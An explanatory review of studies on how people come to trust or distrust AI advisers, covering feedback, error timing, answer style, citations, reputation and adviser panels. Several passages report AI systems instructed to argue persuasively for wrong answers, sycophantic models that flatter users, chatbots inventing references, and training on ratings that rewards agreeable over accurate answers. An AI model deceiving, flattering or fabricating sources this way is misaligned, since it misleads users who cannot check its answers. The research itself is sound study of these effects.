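In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants tended to trust the assistant from the start, and their trust fell when feedback showed that it was wrong. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to the assistant only after it had proved itself. In Experiment 1, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, where nobody learned the right answers, the persuasion rate did not change systematically.

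Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. The AI adviser was GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. The researchers recruited adults in the United States online and had some of them act as advisers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%. Across all the conversations, including those where they agreed, the figures were 83% and 65%.

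The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that people trust AI more than experts. They also often had to defend an answer they had initially rejected, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI.

The success rate of the AI with a perfect record rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which is not a significant increase. That comparison was somewhat unfair because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversations, which made persuasion easier. The rise to 90% was just significant when measured from a better-matched starting point of 74%, but it was not significant in another version of the analysis. The Experiment 3 figures also suggest that confirmed successes can build trust.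 The always-right assistant persuaded 67% of students who had seen its successes confirmed and 38% of those who had not.

Jones and colleagues describe trust in these assistants as "lost rather than gained", which is a little too strong. The formula for an ideal learner explains the pattern more simply. A user who starts at 80% trust should gain only 6 points from four right answers but lose 23 from four wrong ones, so even a perfectly rational user who begins with high trust has more trust to lose than to gain.

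### Mistakes and deliberate misleading

Participants who had worked out that the assistant was unreliable still couldn't tell why. After Experiment 1, those who had used the always-wrong assistant rated two explanations for its false statements on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave 5.7 to honest error and 5.9 to an instruction to mislead them. The second explanation was true, since GPT-4.5 could have answered the questions correctly without that instruction.

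The participants had little evidence about whether the adviser was honest. Getting all four two-choice questions wrong might have raised suspicions, since random guessing would do that only one time in 16. But these were trick questions that many people get wrong, so an honest but misinformed adviser could easily have had the same record.

The two explanations call for different responses. If a chatbot is bad at arithmetic, its user can check the sums and keep using it for letters. If it puts its developer first, like the holiday assistant that favoured paying airlines, the user needs to be wary wherever the developer's interests differ from hers. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake a system working against them for an incompetent one and respond with too little caution.

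### How far the results apply

The finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Experiment 4 had older and more varied participants, but all the advice-takers got feedback, so it doesn't test whether the finding holds for them. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and people might check more carefully when their own money or health is at stake. Even then, the teacher would have trouble checking a tax rule she has never heard of.

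The advisers were also unusual. Everyday chatbots are right far more often than an assistant that is always wrong, and when they are wrong, they have not usually been instructed to win the argument. An accidental error may come with weaker arguments than a planned one. However, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded the point, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, so newer models may be harder to resist when they argue for something false.

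Five short chats in one sitting are also a poor substitute for a year of use. Feedback in the experiments was either immediate and authoritative or absent, whereas the teacher gets bits of feedback from failed cakes, friends and the tax office. The experiments show that a clear record of errors can reduce reliance and that a few conversations without any feedback may not, but they don't show how much she learns from the limited feedback she gets.

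### The severity and timing of errors

Unlike the ideal learner in the formula, people give an error more or less weight depending on when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, which came first, last or at a random point. The false alarm was serious for some and minor for others. A comparison group saw no mistakes.

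Trust was lowest when a serious error came last, averaging 2.72 on a scale of 1 to 5. It averaged 3.35 when a minor error came last, even though the two groups had seen equally accurate systems. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues found significant differences between specific conditions only in the military setting, where a serious final error lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. On social media, people seemed more forgiving, especially if the error came early and a run of correct answers followed. The evidence that severity and timing reinforce each other is fairly weak, because when the researchers excluded people who had seen no errors, each factor still mattered by itself but the combined effect was no longer significant. They also cite an earlier study of robots in which severe errors did more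 damage at the beginning than at the end.

It can be reasonable to give a serious error more weight. A system that is wrong once in 14 images may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but far too unreliable for identifying military threats. Recent errors can also deserve more weight if the system has changed, as a chatbot may after an update. Neither reason explains why the order of 14 images in a single session should matter so much. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this order effect by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well, raising users' trust without making the system more accurate.

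## How the style of an answer changes trust

When the teacher asks her chatbot about a tax rule she has never heard of, she can't judge whether the answer is right, and she may never find out. But she can see whether it sounds confident, runs to four paragraphs, opens with a compliment or ends with links to sources. Psychologists call such features of style cues, visible signs that people use to infer something they can't see.

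Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, list several mental shortcuts that lead people to trust chatbots based on cues. One is the halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality, such as polite or fluent writing, assume others, such as accuracy. Another is authority bias, the assumption that a source that seems knowledgeable must be correct. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, adds that people find AI answers more credible when they appear inside search engines and email programs they already trust. Both pieces make arguments without presenting data of their own, but experimenters have tested several of the cues.

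Fluency is some evidence of a person's knowledge, since someone who can explain a tax rule fluently and in detail has usually studied it. But a chatbot can be just as fluent about a rule it has made up. A cue such as fluency or confidence helps users judge an answer only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. If 90% of a chatbot's right answers sound confident and so do 90% of its wrong ones, a confident tone doesn't help users tell them apart.

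### Confidence and length

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, which roughly measure its internal confidence. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well the text conveys that confidence to readers. They showed 122 Americans a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, along with its ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

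The researchers then paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the person was more confident in the right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. They scored the models' internal confidence the same way.

| Questions and model | Model's internal confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
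| Trivia, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did little better than chance at telling them apart. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In an experiment with another 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the style of the models' answers. They set the stated confidence to "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. They also varied the length, from a bare statement of about nine words to an explanation of about 60 to 115 words, depending on the model.

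Both the wording and the length of an answer affected people's confidence. The evidence was stronger for wording, with results over 100 times more probable if wording matters than if it doesn't. People were also more confident when explanations were long than when they were short, and least confident when there were none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the results favoured no real difference by about four to one.

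The wording test has a flaw, because a model that has to sound unsure may also argue badly. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When it had to express doubt, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers who lost confidence may have been reacting to the bad argument as well as to the words "not sure".

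All three models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. That could narrow the gap between people's confidence and the models' accuracy, but it is no reason to think that longer answers have stopped impressing readers.

### Warmth

A friendly manner suggests goodwill, much as a human-like manner did to the Reddit users in Mao and colleagues' study. People may be slower to doubt an adviser who seems to mean well.

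*The Decision to Verify*, published in May 2026, describes an experiment on whether warmth makes people less likely to check a chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some participants, chosen at random, saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

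Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right, but it seemed to affect agreement. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). This need not lower scores, because each question had three wrong options, and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

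The figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Across all answers, it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.077). A single result at the 3% level is weak evidence among so many comparisons. If the effect is real, the simplest reading is that people agree somewhat more with a warm chatbot whether or not it is right.

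Warmth may also have a larger effect than the experiment showed, because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. They rated it 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

Whether people checked depended mostly on who they were. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. Participants who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to open any. Opening more websites didn't predict a better score, perhaps because the researchers deliberately wrote questions on which online sources conflict.

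Both chatbots started from the same answers, so warmth couldn't be a guide to accuracy. The study also cites an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It might build trust partly because people enjoy hearing that they behaved well, and partly because an answer that agrees with them seems accurate. If a user is sure she was right in a quarrel with her sister, a chatbot that takes her side has, as far as she can tell, given the correct answer.

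In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

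Compared with participants who talked to the disapproving version, those who talked to the approving one rated it 8% higher on competence and reliability and 9% higher on moral character. They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Afterwards they were more convinced that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

These differences in trust are modest, and they can't show that praise raises trust, because the study had no neutral model for comparison. Criticism may have lowered trust instead. The disapproving model was instructed to condemn people whatever they had done, which isn't honest feedback, so participants had reason to distrust it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline, but say that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

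A chatbot's approval is weak evidence that the user behaved well. In one study, researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The forum's verdicts are social judgements that can be mistaken, and some of the models were already old when the study appeared, but users still should not be much reassured when a system like this tells them they did nothing wrong.

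Tone mattered much less than approval. In another of the experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that was either friendly or machine-like. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and little effect on their trust. This fits the weak results for warmth.

In a further experiment, the researchers showed 801 people AI-written replies but told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those who believed the replies came from an AI trusted them less and thought they were worse, but approval swayed both groups about equally. A user can therefore sincerely tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI and still feel surer of herself after a chatbot agrees with her.

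### Citations

A link to a source suggests that somebody else supports the claim and that the reader could check it. Both are reasons to trust an answer, but only if the source exists and supports what the chatbot wrote. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) warns that chatbots frequently invent references.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, while others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants could see a link's web address only by hovering over its number.

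People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. According to the study's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the results in the main text are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. The main text directly compares random citations with none only once, using just the answers whose random citations people had looked at. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, which is not a significant difference.

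Participants rarely checked citations, moving the mouse over one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. In the other 90%, they couldn't tell random citations from relevant ones, because both appeared only as numbers in brackets. Random links could still have lowered trust more widely if people who noticed one became suspicious of later answers, and 83 of the 197 participants shown citations checked at least once. The two groups may also have differed by chance. The main analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are.

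People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that people checked because they were already suspicious, but the experiment can't rule out that some became suspicious because of what they found.

The chatbot wrote its answer before the researchers searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations had no influence on the answer. Any extra trust therefore came from how the answer looked. When a system retrieves documents before it writes, the documents can correct the model's errors, so a citation may be a sign of a better answer. But readers still have to open the link to find out, which these figures suggest they are unlikely to do.

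### Making the cues honest

Since people respond to "I'm not sure", developers could have a model say it only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalyzing only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

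This was a simulation using existing ratings, and nobody used a chatbot that behaved this way throughout. It also depends on the model's internal confidence being roughly accurate, but GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were somewhat overconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

However, participants' own answers to those questions got no more accurate. They had followed the model 82% of the time, and when they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answers to the same questions were right in 39%. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. At home, the teacher could respond to "I'm not sure" by calling the tax office, but the experiment gave her no equivalent option.

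Developers can also describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (May 2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tried this with 418 British adults and an AI system that assesses photographs of skin for melanoma. Everyone received a general introduction. One group also saw a confident and an unconfident prediction, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result a great deal. Participants then rated 15 predictions, and those who best estimated the system's accuracy received a bonus.

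Disclosing the limitations had no significant effect on a 30-question measure of trust in the system, once the researchers allowed for differences such as people's general readiness to trust AI. It did affect ratings of individual predictions, but only compared with a group that had seen no examples. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between participants who saw the warning about altered photographs and those who saw the same kinds of examples without it, so the warning itself may have had no effect.

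People's trust also did not become better matched to the system's accuracy over the 15 cases. This agrees with the feedback experiments, because these participants never learned which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read. This holds for their measure of calibration, the distance between a person's trust and the system's accuracy on the cases that person saw. For individual predictions, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance and the introduction for about 3%. But the distance would vary with the system's accuracy even if everyone gave a rating of 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw. Neither the cases nor the introduction had much influence on the ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further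 5.4%.

Melanoma scores are very different from chatbot conversations, but there is a general reason to expect doubt about a particular answer to help more than a warning at the start. "This system can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so at best it makes the teacher a little warier of all of them, including the correct ones. If the chatbot says "I'm not sure about this deadline," she knows which answer to check.

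### Training a system to win approval

Users have less confidence in an answer that admits doubt, so admitting it is a commercial disadvantage. Gulati and Oliver suggest that openness about errors and limitations could reduce trust in chatbots generally, because some of that trust depends on users not knowing about them. They compare a chatbot to a skilled salesperson, with goals set by the company that deploys it. Companies can gain trust they haven't earned, as the comparison suggests, but it is too sweeping if it implies that trust in chatbots is mostly undeserved.

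Over many rounds of training, a chatbot could become more trusted and less accurate without anyone intending to deceive users. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Raters who can't check the facts will reward whatever looks accurate to them, so a long, confident answer that agrees with the user may be rated above a short one that is correct but unwelcome.

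Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, and that developers have little reason to prevent this because flattery brings users back. Their experiments partly support this argument. People preferred an approving model and said they were more likely to use it again, but the researchers didn't track whether they did, retrain a model on those preferences or measure any loss of accuracy. Developers also have some reasons to limit flattery, as OpenAI showed in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

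Satisfaction scores rise in the same way whether a chatbot has become more accurate or only more agreeable, so a developer has to check a sample of answers against the facts and see whether users' confidence has risen more for the right ones than for the wrong ones. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment would have failed that test, although a company measuring only users' confidence would have counted them as an improvement.

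## How reputation and social proof shape reliance

The retired teacher's brother has never used a chatbot, so he can't judge one by its answers, but he probably has an opinion anyway. He may know which company makes ChatGPT, have heard his sister praise its recipes, and remember a news story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. He may also have read that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, or seen a table that ranks chatbots by score. A system's reputation is what people believe about it based on what others say about it and its maker. Social proof means treating other people's use or approval of something as a reason to use or approve of it too.

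A user can learn more from some of these sources than from others. A familiar maker is some evidence of quality, since a company with a good name has something to lose, but a firm can make an excellent search engine and a poor tool for medical advice. News stories cover unusual events, so a user who reads about one dangerous answer learns that such answers happen, but not whether they happen once in a hundred times or once in ten million.

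His sister knows what he needs, and he can ask her questions, but she can only tell him what she has noticed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers could hardly tell a good assistant from a bad one. Her recommendation is good evidence that the chatbot is fast and handles recipes well, but much weaker evidence about how well it handles questions about medicines.

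The number of users has the same weakness, because it is a count of many people like her. It is even weaker evidence if those people chose their chatbot based on what the others used.

### How copying becomes a cascade

Following other people is sensible when they have tried something and formed their opinions separately. If 100 people each test two restaurants and 70 prefer the first, a newcomer has good reason to choose it. In what economists call an informational cascade, people copy earlier choosers and stop acting on what they have seen for themselves. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory in 1992.

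Suppose chatbot A is better than chatbot B, but nobody knows this at the start. Each person tries both for an evening and has a 70% chance of forming the right impression. People then choose one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not what impressions they had. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own impression. The first two people both happen to form the wrong impression.

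| Person | Own impression | Earlier choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none | B |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | B, B | B |
| 4 | A | B, B, B | B |
| 5 | A | B, B, B, B | B |

The third person can work out that the first two both preferred B. Their two impressions outweigh her own preference for A, so she chooses B. The fourth person realises that she would have chosen B whatever her own impression was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All of the first five people use B, even though three of them preferred A.

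A cascade starts as soon as one chatbot is two choices ahead. The first two people both choose the better chatbot 49% of the time and both choose the worse one 9% of the time. Otherwise they split, and the process starts again. The crowd therefore settles on the worse chatbot in 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of cases. If 100 people had instead relied only on their own impressions, the majority would have picked the worse one less than once in 10,000 times.

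If 100 people all use the same chatbot because of a cascade, their choices contain the evidence of only two people. A crowd that splits 70 to 30 contains the evidence of all 100, but a newcomer can easily find the unanimous crowd more convincing.

Everyone in the example is acting sensibly. The third person has an 84% chance of being right if she joins a cascade, compared with 70% if she trusts her own evening's trial whatever the others do. But if she copies the others, people who come later don't learn her own impression.

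Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence. Suppose a reviewer whose tests are right 90% of the time announces that A is better. The odds in favour of B were about 5.4 to 1, and the review shifts them by a factor of nine towards A. The next person will then go by her own impression again, even if a million people already use B.

Real crowds behave partly like this. In 2006, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published an experiment with a music website that offered 48 little-known songs to more than 14,000 visitors. They divided the visitors who could see download counts into eight separate groups, and different songs became hits in different groups. Quality mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but for most songs success also depended a good deal on early luck.

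People can copy distrust as well as trust, and copied distrust may be harder to correct. People who start using a bad chatbot because others do will notice at least some of its mistakes, but if friends follow each other in avoiding a good one, none of them learns anything about it.

### What people think of the brands

The Reuters Institute asked 12,217 people in six countries in June and July 2025 how much they trusted 13 AI products. The table covers OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI (which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram) and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The last column is the share who trust each product divided by the share who have heard of it. These results could be off by two or three points because the published figures are rounded.

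| Product | Trust it | Distrust it | Have not heard of it | Trust it, among those who have heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 17% | 27% | 40% |
| Gemini | 18% | 11% | 50% | 36% |
| Copilot | 12% | 7% | 68% | 38% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 15% | 54% | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 4% | 8% | 80% | 20% |

Among people who know each product, ChatGPT and Copilot are almost equally trusted. ChatGPT's figure in the first column is more than twice Copilot's mostly because more people have heard of ChatGPT. Awareness can change quickly. The share of people who had heard of Gemini rose from 17% to 50% in the year before the survey.

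More people distrust Meta AI and DeepSeek than trust them. The survey didn't collect their reasons. Some respondents may have been thinking of Meta's record with its social networks, and others may have tried Meta AI and disliked it.

Experience is much less likely to explain opinions of DeepSeek. Only 2% of respondents used it weekly, but 12% said they trusted or distrusted it, so at least five in six people with a view did not use it weekly. The Reuters Institute suggests that DeepSeek became well known through news coverage in January 2025, when it released a model that commentators saw as a threat to American dominance in AI. People who knew it mainly from that coverage would have learned more about US-China rivalry than about the quality of its answers.

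A product's reputation also varies from country to country. In Argentina, 37% of people trusted ChatGPT, but only 20% did in the United Kingdom, where more people distrusted it than trusted it. Even for DeepSeek, slightly more Argentines expressed trust than distrust. Experience with AI could explain some of the difference, since 51% of Argentines used an AI system every week, compared with 28% of Britons.

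### When reputation stops mattering

Reputation should matter less to people who have plenty of their own experience with a tool. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, about two thirds of whom used ChatGPT more than once a week. The students rated ChatGPT on seven qualities, including expertise, ease of use and reputation, and rated their overall trust in it.

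Students' ratings of ChatGPT's reputation correlated with their trust in it at only 0.23, compared with 0.55 for its expertise. Students who thought ChatGPT competent and ethically sound trusted it more, but reputation did not help predict trust once the researchers put all seven ratings into one statistical model. Reputation's estimated effect was −0.01 on a five-point scale, and chance would produce an effect at least that large about 95% of the time.

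Reputation could still have mattered to these students indirectly. If a student believed ChatGPT was an expert because everyone said so, her rating for expertise would already include the effect of its reputation, and a model that holds expertise constant would hide that effect. The sample is also small, so a correlation of 0.23 among 115 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.40. All the students rated the same famous product, so the survey can't show how they would choose between a known name and an unknown one.

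One interview describes how experience can replace a good first impression. A postgraduate student, whom the researchers call Ishaan, began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information. He then looked up the references it gave him and found that they didn't exist. After that, he still used it for grammar and summaries but no longer trusted it for more complex work.

The brother has had no such experience, so we can learn little about him from the students' results. Brand surveys are probably the better guide to people like him, and they suggest that many people form a view of a chatbot before they have used it much.

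### Hearing that others use an algorithm

Several of these influences usually occur together. A famous chatbot has more users, more news coverage and more recommendations from friends, so their effects are hard to separate in surveys. Experimenters can isolate social proof by telling only some participants that other people use an algorithm.

In an early study of this kind, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) offered people an algorithm's help with solving mazes. People were more likely to accept it if they had heard that others used it. This may have been reasonable, because people solving a maze soon find out whether the algorithm helps, so other people's willingness to use it is decent evidence that it works. Popularity is weaker evidence that tax advice is good, because few users can check the advice as easily.

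People may follow a crowd because they think it is probably correct, or because they don't want to stand out. Psychologists call the first informational conformity and the second normative conformity. In a classic experiment by Solomon Asch, participants had to make an easy visual judgement after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group on 37% of trials. Since the right answer was obvious, they probably conformed partly because they wanted to fit in.

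### When several AI advisers agree

Users can now seek their own social proof by asking several chatbots the same question. If all of them agree, the answer seems safer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how 260 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site responded to such panels of chatbots.

Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind. Some predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each one, they gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each with a short written explanation, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while the participants' initial answers were right 64% of the time.

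Three advisers helped somewhat more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant, and five advisers did not help significantly more than one on any task.

In theory, a larger panel helps more. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. With five advisers, that rises to 84%. But Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they almost certainly shared many mistakes. Participants also often ignored the majority.

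Agreement among the advisers on a panel had a much larger effect than the number of advisers. The next table compares unanimous panels with panels that split two to one. It covers cases where participants had three advisers and their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous / split | Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / split |
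|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

Participants followed both good and bad advice more often when the panel was unanimous. On the income task, they abandoned four out of five correct answers when a unanimous panel was wrong. A single dissenting adviser made participants much more willing to keep a correct answer, but also more likely to reject a correct majority, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. When participants initially disagreed with the majority on the income task, their final answers were right 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 51% with a split one. The gaps on the other two tasks were not significant.

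A three-to-two split among five advisers was even less useful. Participants' final answers were then no more accurate than their first ones on any of the three tasks, whereas a four-to-one split improved accuracy on all of them. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a nearly even split gives little evidence about which answer is right.

The researchers didn't control when the advisers agreed, so unanimous cases may also have been easier ones, and following a unanimous panel was often the right policy. The value of agreement depends on how independent the advisers are. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an answer they all give is right about 93% of the time. If the three are copies of one system, their shared answer is right 70% of the time. When a user checks ChatGPT's answer by asking Gemini, the value of agreement between the two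 is somewhere in between, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. She would usually learn more from the tax office's website.

Some participants seem to have felt social pressure from the AI advisers. One wrote of a panel with a majority, "I felt I had to go along." But average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent, switched more often. Only three of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In a second study, with 88 more participants, a more human-like presentation made the advisers seem more useful on some tasks but had no average effect on performance. Most people who followed a panel probably just thought it was more likely to be right.

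### A market full of poor systems

So far, the brother has relied on what other people do and say. He could also look for direct information about quality, such as an accuracy score. To see why such information matters, suppose he can't tell good systems from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using used cars. Buyers can't recognise a "lemon", a car with hidden defects, so they will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, the average quality drops and the price falls further.

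Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a market of this kind for AI systems and studied the buyers. In the study, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after every decision whether it had been right.

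Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. Some people saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems but also for a third of the poor ones, much as a program can do well on a standard test and badly on real cases. A final group of 30 people, whose market contained nine poor systems, also saw a rating of the data behind each system and could identify the good one with certainty.

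The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The first two columns of figures below follow from the study's design, and the last column shows what participants did.

| Poor systems out of ten | Correct answers if one delegates at random | Correct answers if one delegates only to systems with a high score | Share of decisions participants delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
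| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time and sees only names should always delegate in the first market and never in the other two. If she sees accuracy scores, she should delegate in the first two. Participants adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough, using the AI too little where most systems were good and too much where most were bad.

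They also learned little about the market, even with clear feedback on every decision. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three, underestimated it when there were six or nine, and didn't significantly improve with practice. Biswas and colleagues likewise found that people often leave their estimates unchanged after feedback.

Accuracy scores changed which systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they delegated, so the last column combines people with and without scores. The scores cut the odds of delegating to a poor system by about 91% when three of the ten systems were poor, 60% when six were, and 55% when nine were. People who saw scores got about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions in the market with three poor systems and 0.8 more in the market with six. They did not gain significantly in the market with nine, because three out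 of four systems with a high score were still poor.

Full information helped the most, adding about three correct answers in every ten. Yet participants who could see which system was right 90% of the time delegated only 58% of their decisions to an AI. By answering the rest themselves, they gave up about 18% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but didn't test these explanations. This group had only 30 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

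The experiment was harsher than the real market in one respect. The researchers replaced all ten systems after every decision, so no system could build a reputation. Real chatbots keep their names for years, so people can hear about one before they try it. The experiment also fixed the cost of using an AI, so it doesn't show whether poor systems would drive out good ones, as in Akerlof's theory.

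### An adviser of unknown quality

People have expectations of AI in general, even when a particular product has no reputation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured how far those expectations lead people to rely on a bad adviser. They gave 545 Americans transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. After guessing who was telling the truth in five transcripts, participants saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They earned a $3 bonus if one randomly chosen final answer was correct.

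The guesses came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of a larger set of 132 transcripts. By choosing which transcripts to use, the researchers created three advisers that were right on one, two or three out of five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the least accurate adviser did worse than chance. The researchers told half the participants how accurate their adviser was and told the rest only that it was an AI.

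| Adviser's accuracy | Switched to the AI, accuracy hidden | Switched to the AI, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Participants who didn't know the accuracy relied on all three advisers about equally. Whichever adviser they had, they thought the AI had got three of the five guesses right, on average. The researchers asked smaller groups the same question before they saw any of the guesses, with a reward for being correct, and the average was again about three. These people were applying a belief they already held about AI to a system they knew nothing about.

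That belief happened to be correct for the best adviser, which raised people's accuracy by about ten points whether or not they knew how good it was. Telling them did not significantly change how often they followed its advice. The belief was too favorable to the other two advisers, and people who learned the true figure relied on them less.

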